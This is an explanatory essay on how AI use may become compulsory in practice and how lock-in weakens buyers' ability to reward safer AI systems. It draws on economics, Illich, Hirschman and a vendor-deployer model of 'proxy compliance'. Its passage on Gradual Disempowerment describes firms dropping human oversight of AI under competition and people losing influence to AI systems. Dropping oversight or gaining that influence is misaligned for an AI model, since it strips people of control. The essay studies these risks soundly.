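# How AI use could become compulsory in practice, and what that means for choosing safer systems

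## How an optional technology becomes compulsory: the basic ideas

Some technologies become very hard to refuse even though no law requires people to use them. Employers, public offices, shops and friends come to rely on them, and people who don't use them lose work or services. The internet is the familiar example. People disagree about whether AI systems (programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write, answer questions and carry out tasks on request) are going the same way, and about how that would affect users' power to choose the safer ones.

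Air travel provides a small example of this process. Until November 2025, Ryanair passengers could print their boarding passes at home. On 12 November the airline stopped issuing paper passes, according to its help page, *Digital Boarding Pass*. Passengers now check in online and get their pass in the airline's phone app. Someone without a smartphone can still fly, because airport staff will print a pass for free if that person has already checked in online. Anyone who has not checked in online pays a fee.

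The British consumer organisation Which? quoted Ryanair's September 2025 estimate that about 20% of its passengers relied on printed passes, in *Ryanair bans paper boarding passes from November*. Ryanair told investors in *Day One of Digital Boarding Passes* (2025) that over 98% of passengers turned up with a digital pass on the first morning of the new system. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many people who used to print a pass surely had a phone with them anyway, and a count at the gate misses anyone who gave up on flying with Ryanair. Still, a habit of roughly one passenger in five nearly disappeared in about two months without a vote in any parliament.

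### Compulsory in practice

A technology is compulsory in practice (a "de facto mandate") when no general law requires it but refusing it means losing a job, a service or a market that most people cannot give up. When the law does require a technology, a legislature or regulator writes the rule, usually with exemptions, and people who object know whom to take to court. Practical compulsion tends to build up from many separate decisions, each made for a decent reason. Ryanair, for example, expects to save up to €40 million a year with digital-only boarding passes. Nobody has to justify the combined effect of these decisions.

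Dariusz Kloza, a human rights researcher at Ghent University, argued in Völkerrechtsblog's *It's All About Choice* (2021) that going online, once optional, had become an obligation in practice for anyone who exercises a right or fulfils a duty. Banking, passenger location forms and applications for social assistance were available mainly, and sometimes only, through the internet. Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues repeated the claim in *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (2025) and warned that the change has profound consequences for democracy.

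The definition's threshold is hard to set, because almost any refusal has some drawback. European human rights lawyers have the same difficulty. Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025), in *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, conclude that a person claiming a right to stay offline would have to show that being forced online causes more than trivial inconvenience. Ryanair's app on its own probably doesn't meet that test. People without phones can still use the airport desk, and most travellers can choose another airline, although Which? points out that Ryanair may be one of the only carriers at some regional airports. The airline's rules do compel internet access, because even the free printed pass requires online check-in. The internet as a whole meets the test because banks, car parks and doctors' surgeries are also making similar changes.

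A legal right to refuse AI also does not guarantee that people can refuse it in practice. California's consumer privacy law gives employees a right to opt out of decisions driven by AI. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), a law paper, argues that this right is largely symbolic because many workers never use it, since opting out can make them look resistant to technology and may put their jobs or promotions at risk.

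### Four routes

The route to compulsion that economists have studied most is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, a parent who stays off the messaging app where their child's class arranges everything misses the arrangements. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct network effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, in which more buyers of a machine encourage others to write more and better software for it. People join the network they think others will join, so the one they expect to win does. Users can therefore settle on an inferior product (economists still argue over whether the QWERTY keyboard is an example), or fall into a collective trap, in which people use a product only because others do and many would prefer that nobody had it.

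An institution can make a technology compulsory even if few people already use it. A government that accepts a travel form only through its website makes the internet compulsory for every traveller on the day the rule takes effect. An institution can impose this kind of requirement with a single decision and remove it with another.

Competition and network effects both make a technology harder to refuse as more people adopt it, but they work in nearly opposite ways. A new telephone subscriber makes everyone else's telephone more useful, whereas a firm that adopts a cost-cutting tool makes its competitors worse off. If a translation agency's rivals quote half its price because software now writes their first drafts, the agency has to follow them or lose the work. Once every agency has followed, customers may enjoy lower prices, but the tool no longer gives any agency an advantage, and none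 can afford to drop it.

An optional technology can also become compulsory when providers withdraw the older alternative, as Ryanair did when it stopped issuing paper boarding passes. *Digital Done Right* (2026), a study by Age UK, the British charity for older people, found that people can often still manage their money, pay for parking or book a health service appointment without going online, but that these alternatives are "gradually being whittled away". Providers publicise many of them poorly and advertise some only online. Withdrawal also reinforces itself, because every customer who moves to the app leaves fewer people to share the cost of the counter. That strengthens the case for closing the counter, and closing it pushes the remaining customers onto the app.

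These routes often combine. For example, a company may adopt a tool after seeing a rival succeed with it, then require its staff to use it, and a year later cancel the old software.

### Switching costs and lock-in

These ideas concern whether a person must use a kind of technology. A separate body of economics deals with whether the person can switch suppliers.

A switching cost is everything a user loses or pays when changing suppliers, including time, data and retraining. Klemperer gives the examples of closing one bank account and opening another, learning a new software package, and giving up an airline's frequent-flyer points. For digital products, *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy* (2022), an OECD background note, lists lost data, the time to set up a new account, related products that stop working properly, the effort of learning a new system, and content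 the user must buy again, which is the only one of these that appears on a bill.

Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier they would leave if switching took no money or effort. It is a matter of degree. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, says that "lock-in is seldom absolute".

Suppose a rival product is worth 10 more a year to a user than the one she has, in any unit, and switching costs her 40 once. After *T* years on the new product she is ahead by 10 × *T* − 40, so she should switch only if she expects to keep it for more than four years. If she values money next year at a tenth less than money now, she would need to keep it for more than five. The same calculation shows how far her current supplier can fall behind without losing her. If she expects to keep any product for only two years, a rival must be better by more than 20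 a year to win her over.

In a fast-moving market, new products may be much better than old ones, which raises the 10 in this calculation. But a user who expects an even better product next spring has a short *T* and may sensibly wait.

Portability and multi-homing can both reduce the moving cost of 40. Portability is the ability to take one's data, settings and tools to another supplier. If it cuts the cost to 15, the user recovers it in a year and a half. Multi-homing is the use of several competing suppliers at the same time. It lets a user try the rival on a few tasks without giving up the old product, so newcomers can get started without winning a customer outright. The OECD note warns against reading too much into multi-homing, since people may install two apps without using both, or keep a second product for a special purpose without regarding it as a substitute for the first. Multi-homing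 does seem to be common among users of AI chat products. In a small survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% of users kept to a single platform.

Network effects add a barrier to switching that no user can overcome alone. If the rival is worth 10 more to a user only when her colleagues switch too, she never gains by switching alone, even if all of them would gain by switching together. Farrell and Klemperer call this barrier a collective switching cost.

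### Two claims to keep apart

Having to use some AI is different from being stuck with a particular AI system, and either can be true without the other. People often conflate the two when discussing AI.

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, plainly cannot do without AI. It first built its product entirely on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2025 it tested alternatives on legal tasks, found that seven models beat its original system, three of them from other laboratories, and added models from Anthropic and Google. It now sends each task to whichever of the three suppliers does it best. The case comes from *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), which also cites a survey of 100 very large companies in which the share using three or more families of models rose from 68% in May 2025 to 81% in January 2026. (A company that uses three suppliers may still find it painful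 to drop one of them, so the figure is better evidence of choice at the start than of easy exit.)

*One Is Not Enough*, a diary study by Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), gives an example of the reverse case. It followed ten adults in their twenties, all of whom already used at least two AI services, for four days. One, a wildlife photographer, kept to Google's Gemini for his personal hobbies, though nobody requires him to use AI for them. Gemini already had information about how much he cares about birds, and he reckoned that teaching Claude the same could take a whole day, which he found "just too annoying". He also liked that Gemini identifies birds as a birdwatcher would, by checking the beak and leg feathers, so he stayed partly out of preference. Lock-in is only the part of his reason for staying that would disappear if switching took no effort. Four of the ten sometimes stayed with a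 familiar system for similar reasons. The study shows that this happens but not how often, because the sample was small and included only people who used several services.

An organisation may also be able to choose its AI system when its employees cannot. The company that supplies the system is the vendor, and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer. A deployer that can change vendors every year may still require its staff to use the one assistant it has licensed.

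### Choosing by safety

From here on, a "safer system" means an AI system that is less likely to do harm through error, misuse, or pursuing aims that its makers and users did not intend. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims they did intend, so it mainly affects the third kind of harm. A system can do well at avoiding one kind of harm and badly at avoiding another. For example, a system that reliably refuses to help a burglar might still give wrong drug doses, and a hospital would care more about the doses.

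Buyers can reward a safer system only under four conditions. Systems must differ in safety, and buyers must be able to tell which is safer, care about the difference, and be able to switch. In the earlier calculation, the 10 a year can now stand for what a safer rival is worth to a buyer. If the systems are equally safe, that value is zero. If she is only half convinced that the difference is real, she should count it as 5, and the time needed to recover a switching cost of 40 doubles to eight years. If the harm would fall mostly on strangers, as with much misuse, she may value it at 2 and need twenty years. The 40 depends on how easily she can switch. A weakness in one condition therefore makes the others harder to satisfy, and easy switching achieves little where nobody can see which system is safer.

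Large buyers can partly address the difficulty of telling which systems are safer by setting a procurement floor, the minimum evidence or documentation they require before buying. The risk is proxy compliance, in which a vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

Lock-in acts directly on the fourth condition. Having to use some AI, by contrast, leaves a buyer free to compare systems and switch between them, but it removes the option of using none, which a cautious buyer would want if every system on sale seemed too risky.

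Views on where this leads fall roughly into four groups. Some people hold that AI use is becoming compulsory in practice, because each new adopter makes it harder for everyone else to abstain. Others worry more about lock-in, and expect users and firms to become so tied to particular systems that they won't switch to a safer rival. A more optimistic group expects buyers to stay free to choose, since they already use several systems side by side and vendors compete hard for their business. The fourth group sees some good in compulsion, arguing that official requirements and a market with few large players can force through safety measures that scattered buyers would never have secured.

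## The view that AI use is becoming compulsory

People who think AI use is becoming compulsory mainly point to how other people's adoption affects workers, firms and governments that would rather not use it, and less to AI's popularity. The underlying idea dates from around the early 1970s.

### Radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) called the dominance of one type of product, rather than one brand, a "radical monopoly". If Coca-Cola had the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer. The monopoly would become radical only if thirsty people had no real alternative to Coke. His main example was the car in Los Angeles. Highways cut through the city and pushed places further apart, so people needed a car, whether a Ford or a Chevrolet, to cover distances that cars had helped to create.

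Illich did not write about AI, but the same mechanism easily applies to it. Suppose residents start using AI to write their objections to building projects, the objections grow from one page to thirty, and the council starts using AI to sort them. A resident who sends in one handwritten page now has a harder time getting noticed. Being able to choose between AI assistants doesn't help her if she doesn't want to use one.

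Illich's account of funerals in Mexico shows how a service can become largely compulsory in practice before the law requires it. A generation earlier, families had held the wake, funeral and dinner themselves, and needed only a gravedigger and a priest from outside. The first funeral homes struggled to find clients because even in large cities people still knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began selling packages that included the casket, church service and embalming. Legislators moved to make the undertaker compulsory only after that.

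Illich also doubted that safer products would help. When drivers found that their cars were dangerous, they organised and won better cars and better roads. In his view this only deepened society's dependence on cars and made life worse for people who wanted to walk. By the same reasoning, buyers who succeed in rewarding safer AI systems may make it harder to avoid AI altogether, because trust brings in more users. That is a real loss to someone who wants to be able to abstain, though someone whose main fear is a fatal error would still choose the safer product.

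Illich offered no test for when a monopoly has become radical. He thought nobody could define an intolerable monopoly in advance, and that people generally discover one too late. So although his idea describes cars well, it is a poor tool for forecasting AI. It also doesn't explain why people who saw the danger coming would fail to stop it.

### Competition between firms and between states

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) answer that question by pointing to competition. Beyond the loss of an opt-out, they argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seizes power. Their argument about opting out can be set out in six steps.

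1. AI systems become able to do most of the work that people do, more cheaply or better.
2. A firm or state that keeps people in those roles falls behind rivals that do not.
3. No authority holds all the rivals to a common limit.
4. Firms and states that would prefer to keep people must therefore follow their rivals or lose their place to them.
5. Economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation.
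6. Once that need goes, people lose influence, including the influence they would need to reverse the change.

The first step is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes continued progress in AI capability but not a sudden leap. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

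The second step is also empirical, and it is probably truer in some markets than in others. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect it. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night and update it quickly, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. States compete in defence, economic planning and diplomacy, where a government that relies on people may fall behind one that hands more decisions to AI.

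This kind of competition would hurt companies that use AI cautiously as well as those that refuse to use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight of their AI systems to be at a significant disadvantage, because checking takes time. A bank might adopt AI with careful human checks, find that a rival approves loans in seconds without them, and drop its own to keep up. The bank could still choose its vendor, but it would be less free to use the product safely.

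Kulveit and colleagues describe two other pressures that make refusing AI harder over time. When firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so fewer people can do the work without AI later. And as more conversation and entertainment pass through AI systems, people who avoid those systems miss more of it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine parts of culture that people could enter only through AI, much as most people now need a lawyer to deal with the courts.

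The third step is a prediction about politics, since governments could limit AI use as they limit other industries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can turn economic power into political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and that states have their own reasons to want more AI. They add that some remedies create new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone else, it no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but they need its support. These points show how regulation could fail, but not that it will. Many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's objections.

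The fifth step rests on two historical observations. Labour's share of American output stayed near 60% for over a century, and governments that live off oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens than governments that live off taxes. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway has a great deal of oil and is thoroughly democratic, although it was a democracy before it found the oil.

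The final step combines a prediction with a judgement about what matters. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy but lose influence over events, which is a catastrophe only for someone who values that influence for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to AI does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

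The claim that AI use is becoming compulsory depends only on the first four steps. Someone can reject the prediction of disempowerment and still expect accountants, airlines and armies to lose the option of working without AI.

### A collective trap in numbers

Competition can make a technology compulsory even when everyone would be better off without it. Suppose that using AI has drawbacks worth 5 to each person, in money, time and worry, and benefits worth 2, so a user ends up at −3 whatever anyone else does. A non-user has neither, but loses 6 times the share of other people who use AI, because those users win the jobs or customers. A non-user therefore ends up at 0 if nobody else uses AI and at −6 if everyone else does.

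| Share of others who use AI | Result for a user | Result for a non-user | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 0 | Don't use |
| 25% | −3 | −1.5 | Don't use |
| 50% | −3 | −3 | No difference |
| 75% | −3 | −4.5 | Use |
| 100% | −3 | −6 | Use |

Using AI is the better choice only when more than half of the others use it, since 6 × ½ = 3. The group can therefore settle with nobody using AI or with everybody using it. If nobody uses it, everyone is at 0 and a lone adopter would drop to −3. If everybody uses it, everyone is at −3 and a lone quitter would drop to −6. Each user is then acting sensibly, but each would gain 3 if they all stopped together. They might vote to ban a product that none of them would give up alone. Illich noticed the same pattern with traffic: "Many more people are against cars than are against driving them." Economists have since found signs of such traps in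 an experiment on students' use of social media.

In this example nobody would start using AI voluntarily, so something, such as a mandate, has to push the share of users past one half. If an employer requires 60% of staff to use AI, each of the others loses 3.6 by abstaining and only 3 by joining, so they join as well. When the employer later drops the rule, nobody quits, because anyone who quit alone would fall to −6. A rule that covered only 40% would have no lasting effect. The others would not join, because they would lose only 2.4 by abstaining, and those it covered would stop using AI once the rule ended.

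A subsidy lowers the threshold for adoption. If a vendor pays each user 2, for example through a discount, using AI costs a net 1 and is worthwhile once one-sixth of the others use it. Suppose a fifth of the population are enthusiasts who would use AI anyway. Without the subsidy, nobody else joins them, because a non-user loses only 1.2, which is less than the full cost of 3. With the subsidy, everyone else joins, and once more than half the population uses AI, the vendor can end the discount without losing them.

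Real groups are less uniform, and small differences between people can greatly affect how many adopt AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a paper on how people decide what to hand over to AI, cites an older finding that people have different thresholds for joining in. Some join once one other person has, while others wait for a group. In a group of ten colleagues, for example, the first might use AI regardless, the second once one person does, the third once two do, and so on. All ten would end up using it without a mandate. If the second colleague were removed, adoption would stop at one person, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two.

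Social expectations can also make people less reluctant to use AI. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants felt more regret when they had chosen AI, but this aversion weakened when the researchers presented AI use as the norm.

A temporary rule in the other direction could in principle undo the trap by bringing the share back below one-half, but getting out may be harder than getting in. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) describes a model of AI in health care in which the cost of adoption falls once a system is embedded and stays lower even if the adoption drive later fails. If the cost in the example falls from 5 to 4, users lose 2 instead of 3, and using AI remains the better choice until the share drops below one-third. If people have also forgotten how to do the work unaided, they lose more by abstaining, and the threshold falls further.

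The health care model also shows that a threshold can keep people from fully adopting a useful technology, as well as keep them using a harmful one. Most of the model's starting points lead to a state in which everyone adopts AI only partly, although full adoption is possible and would be more valuable.

Whether widespread AI use is a trap therefore depends mainly on how much AI benefits its users. If the benefit rises from 2 to 6, everyone adopts AI and ends at +1, better off than if nobody had adopted it. The penalty for refusing is still 6, so AI is just as compulsory as before, but few people would call it a trap. People who find AI useful can accept the argument that it is becoming compulsory and still welcome the result.

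### What experts say about racing

Competition also worries many people who study AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method. Participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 judged each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

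"Competitive dynamics" had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at about 7% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

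These numbers support only part of the argument. The researchers used "competitive dynamics" to mean AI developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. They did not ask whether a hospital or an accountant will be able to refuse AI. The figures are therefore evidence that informed people take the pressure on laboratories and governments seriously, but they are little evidence about the pressure on everyone else. The drop to 7% also counts somewhat against the idea that nobody can restrain a race, although Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high initial ratings had more room to fall.

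The panel's views on who can act bear more directly on whether people can refuse AI. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable groups, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for reducing the risks. One wrote that affected people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage" to do so. Saeri and colleagues chose the panel for its knowledge of AI risks rather than its forecasting record, and they note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the ranking.

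### Do organisations change fast enough?

The main objection is that competition acts through organisations, and organisations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than how quickly capabilities improve. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would keep people in many roles for longer than the first step of the competition argument suggests.

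Narayanan and Kapoor had made the underlying case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected large economic effects to take decades, and they expected people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. There are signs of both the slow pace and the shift to supervision. The Fortune journalist Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, blamed the slow pace partly on caution and partly on bad recruitment. MIT researchers found staff moving towards supervising AI in the twenty-odd firms they studied, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

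AI Futures, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress, replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that the most cautious ones matter little. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, where software for predicting illness or reoffending still relied mostly on decades-old statistical methods. AI Futures answered that doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots themselves, often without asking their institutions. The group also expected AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most, and thought that laboratories face few of the usual obstacles to adoption.

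Each side is probably right about different markets. The share of rivals using AI matters much more to the translation agency in the worked example than the average across the economy. If its customers can move to the cheapest rival within a week, one aggressive adopter may be enough to make the agency use AI too. Patients cannot change hospitals so easily, and a court has no competitors, so hospitals and courts do not face the same pressure to follow the fastest adopters. Employees of an organisation that is slow to adopt AI may still feel pressure from colleagues who use it on their own initiative, and some employers now require its use.

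Slow change would give institutions more time to respond to the pressure to use AI, though it would not remove that pressure. A professional body or regulator can easily protect people who prefer to work without AI before adoption in their field makes abstaining too great a disadvantage. After that point, protecting them requires persuading or compelling a large part of the field to change course together. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to use the extra time to reform themselves so that they can use AI well and withstand its failures, rather than to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake.

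## The view that lock-in will weaken the choice of safer systems

People who worry about lock-in doubt that any freedom to choose the safest system on sale would last if AI became very hard to refuse. They also expect vendors to put less effort into safety once they know their customers won't leave.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary adapted from a speech at the European Parliament, describes how a software company that builds an application on features only one vendor's model has comes to depend on that vendor's decisions. When OpenAI changed the way other software connects to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. The commentary draws a parallel with online platforms, where switching costs grew while the public suffered misinformation, harm to children and loss of privacy. That doesn't prove the switching costs caused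 the harms, and the commentary is mainly about competition rather than safety. The parallel also doesn't explain why customers who can't leave would end up with less safe products.

### Exit and voice

One argument for this view comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a supplier's product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. The supplier learns more from a complaint than from a lost sale, because a complaint explains what is wrong. But the supplier has more reason to listen if the customer could leave. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI system sometimes misreads drug charts, and asks the vendor to fix it. If moving to another vendor would take two years of work, the vendor knows that the hospital will probably still be paying next year, whether or not the problem is fixed.

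Hirschman did not think that easier exit always helps. He noticed that the Nigerian state railway kept performing badly even though trucks offered an alternative. The customers who cared most about reliability moved to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the lost revenue. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa similarly objects to recent scholars who conclude that power comes only from being able to leave easily. He thinks they overlook how limited exit can push people to act together. For example, twenty hospitals tied to the same vendor might negotiate as a group, but if each could leave within a week, the most worried would leave instead.

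Customers who complain as a group need to be able to find one another and agree on what to ask for. Large hospitals can probably do that, but thousands of small firms that use the same assistant would find it much harder. Lock-in therefore weakens a customer who complains alone, but it may not weaken a well-organised group.

### A vendor, a deployer and a switching cost

Two researchers at the University of Bath have turned the worry about lock-in into a mathematical model. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, wanted to explain why AI vendors publish more and more safety documents and test results while harms keep recurring. Their model has two players, a vendor and a deployer. The regulator makes no choices of its own and appears only as a fixed set of rules and penalties. Events happen in this order:

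1. The vendor chooses how much *auditability* to offer, meaning how easily others can check the system, and how much *mitigation* to do, meaning work that makes harm less likely.
2. The deployer sees both, decides whether to adopt the system, and if it does, chooses how closely to monitor it. Building the system into its work creates a switching cost.
3. Harm either happens or doesn't. If usable evidence exists, the regulator penalises the vendor.

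Each unit of mitigation lowers the chance of harm by the same amount, until that chance reaches zero. The chance of usable evidence rises with both auditability and monitoring, though each extra unit adds less than the one before.

The vendor's payoff is the benefit of making the sale, minus the cost of auditability, the cost of mitigation and the expected penalty:

expected penalty = size of penalty × chance of harm × (chance of evidence + exposure to independent audit)

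Independent audit here means checks that need neither the vendor's permission nor the deployer's effort. The deployer's payoff is the value of the system, minus the cost of installing it, the cost of monitoring and the loss it expects to be left with:

expected loss = deployer's exposure to harm × chance of harm × (1 − effective recourse × chance of evidence)

In Burnat and Davidson's model, lock-in reduces effective recourse, the share of its loss that a deployer can recover when it has evidence. They set this share at δ/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost and δ is the share that a deployer with no switching cost could recover. If δ is 1, a deployer with a switching cost of 1 recovers half its loss, and one with a switching cost of 9 recovers a tenth. The formula expresses Hirschman's point about voice, since a deployer with proof of harm but no believable threat to leave gets less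 compensation. Burnat and Davidson assume this relationship rather than deriving it from a bargaining process, so their result depends on that assumption.

If each player acts in its own interest, a higher switching cost makes harm more likely. Evidence becomes worth less to the deployer, and monitoring costs money, so the deployer monitors less. Usable evidence then becomes rarer, which lowers the vendor's expected penalty. Mitigation now saves the vendor less in penalties, so the vendor does less of it. A riskier system also gives the deployer more to look for, which offsets some of the lost recourse but never all of it.

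### Why the vendor stops at the floor

In the model, the deployer adopts the system if and only if its auditability reaches the procurement floor. The vendor offers exactly that minimum because making the system easier to check would bring no more sales. The vendor would also have to pay for extra documents and access, and would give the regulator more evidence to use against it. The deployer would respond to greater auditability by monitoring a little less, but this would not fully offset the vendor's added risk of a penalty.

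Lock-in does not reduce mitigation to zero, because mitigation makes harm less likely, and therefore the penalty too. The vendor keeps adding mitigation until the last unit costs as much as it saves. Part of the saving is indirect, since a deployer has less reason to monitor a safer system, which also suits the vendor.

Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance" when mitigation falls short of what would be best for society. It can fall short because the vendor compares the cost of mitigation with its own expected penalty, which may be much smaller than the harm. The floor also hides the effect of lock-in from a buyer who reads only the documents, because mitigation falls as the switching cost rises but the documents don't change.

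Under the model's adoption rule, the deployer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done but decides whether to buy based only on the floor. The model has only one vendor, so nobody in it chooses the safer of two products. It describes how lock-in can make a vendor neglect a product its customer already has. This is a related but narrower point than the claim that lock-in keeps customers from safer rivals. If buyers compared mitigation before signing, vendors would have a reason to do more of it to win them, although economists have long observed that suppliers tend to court new customers and profit from them once switching has become expensive.

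### The model in numbers

In the worked example, the chance of harm before mitigation is 0.6 and the procurement floor is 0.2. Burnat and Davidson set every other constant to 1, which leaves two equations for the deployer's monitoring (*m*) and the vendor's mitigation (*e*):

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + independent audit

Here exp is the exponential function, and mitigation cannot go above 0.6, because at that point no harm is left to prevent. Monitoring and mitigation depend on each other, so they have to be solved together.

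| Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Burnat and Davidson report the rows with a switching cost of 9 or 1. The rows for unlimited and zero switching cost come from solving the same equations.

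With a switching cost of 9, the deployer recovers only a tenth of any loss it can prove, so it hardly monitors. There is about a 21% chance that usable evidence exists, and 18 of those percentage points come from the auditability that the floor requires. Cutting the switching cost to 1 makes monitoring more than three times as intensive and lowers expected harm by about 27%.

Even if switching is free, expected harm remains near 0.21, about a third of the original risk. A deployer that can leave at any time still pays for its own monitoring, so it monitors only while its own benefit exceeds the cost. As a result, evidence exists about 30% of the time, and the vendor can expect to escape a penalty the other 70%.

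The audit alone accounts for expected harm falling to zero in the last row, which Burnat and Davidson describe as a combination of portability and audit. The floor alone leads the vendor to do 0.18 of mitigation, so an audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to raise mitigation to 0.60, however high the switching cost. With an audit exposure of 1, harm would be zero even with a switching cost of 9. The deployer stops monitoring in this row because no harm is left to find.

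### What would make the vendor do more

Portability, one of four policy levers that Burnat and Davidson study, lowers the switching cost. This makes evidence more valuable to deployers, so they monitor more. Portability helps most where deployers bear much of the harm themselves and have good monitoring tools. The extra monitoring uses resources, though very few in the worked example (0.005, against a fall in harm of 0.10). Where monitoring is expensive, lower switching costs could leave society slightly worse off.

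The other three levers bypass the deployer:

- Independent audit rights let someone outside the vendor's control look for evidence.
- Mandatory incident reporting brings harms to the regulator's attention even if nobody was monitoring.
- Outcome-linked liability makes the vendor pay when harm happens, without a separate search for evidence of what went wrong.

In the worked example these three are interchangeable. With the switching cost still at 9, adding 0.2 of exposure through any of them lowers expected harm from 0.37 to 0.19, slightly below what free switching achieves without them. Raising the procurement floor from 0.2 to 0.5 has about the same effect. But these units do not correspond to anything measurable, so nobody can tell from the model whether a 0.2 increase in audit exposure would be easier to achieve than free switching.

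Each lever can also fail in practice. An auditor paid by the vendor may have as much interest as the vendor in appearing rigorous. Burnat and Davidson treat such audits as adding almost nothing to the vendor's exposure. A reporting duty does little if companies under-report or the regulator doesn't follow up. Liability that requires no proof is a theoretical benchmark, and the European product liability rules that come closest to it still require a claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

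Stronger pressure also makes selling less attractive. In the worked example, the vendor stays in the market only if the sale is worth at least 0.12 to it under high lock-in, and at least 0.20 when the audit forces full mitigation. A vendor with a thin margin might withdraw the product.

### How much of this depends on lock-in

Burnat and Davidson call lock-in "an amplifier rather than a necessary primitive". They find that going from unlimited lock-in to free switching halves expected harm. Even with free switching, the vendor still does too little about safety because the evidence is patchy and the vendor controls much of it, so their results give little support to relying on portability alone to make vendors safe.

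The effect of lock-in also depends on who suffers the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, which leaves companies with too little incentive to prevent them. The same applies to deployers. Suppose a deployer can switch freely but bears only a tenth of the harm, while strangers bear the rest. In the equations, this reduces monitoring by exactly as much as a switching cost of 9, so expected harm is again 0.37. The freedom to switch therefore protects well against wrong drug doses in a hospital that would have to answer for them, but poorly against a chatbot that helps its users defraud other people.

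The model is static: the vendor sells only once, so it cannot lose future sales through a bad reputation. Repeated sales could make vendors more careful, but they could equally make routine paperwork more entrenched. The model also has only one vendor and uses the switching cost to represent competition from rivals. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a separate model of AI vendors that compete with their own customers, defends the same simplification by arguing that many business customers depend mostly on one provider even when several exist, because of their software design, stored data and specialised tools. But it also notes that firms increasingly use software that routes requests to different vendors, which may lower switching costs over time.

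Burnat and Davidson have not fitted the model to data. They present its results as predictions to test, for example by checking whether deployers monitor more closely after a rule change makes it easier to leave. They warn that a simple comparison between industries would be misleading, because riskier industries may also have stronger regulators.

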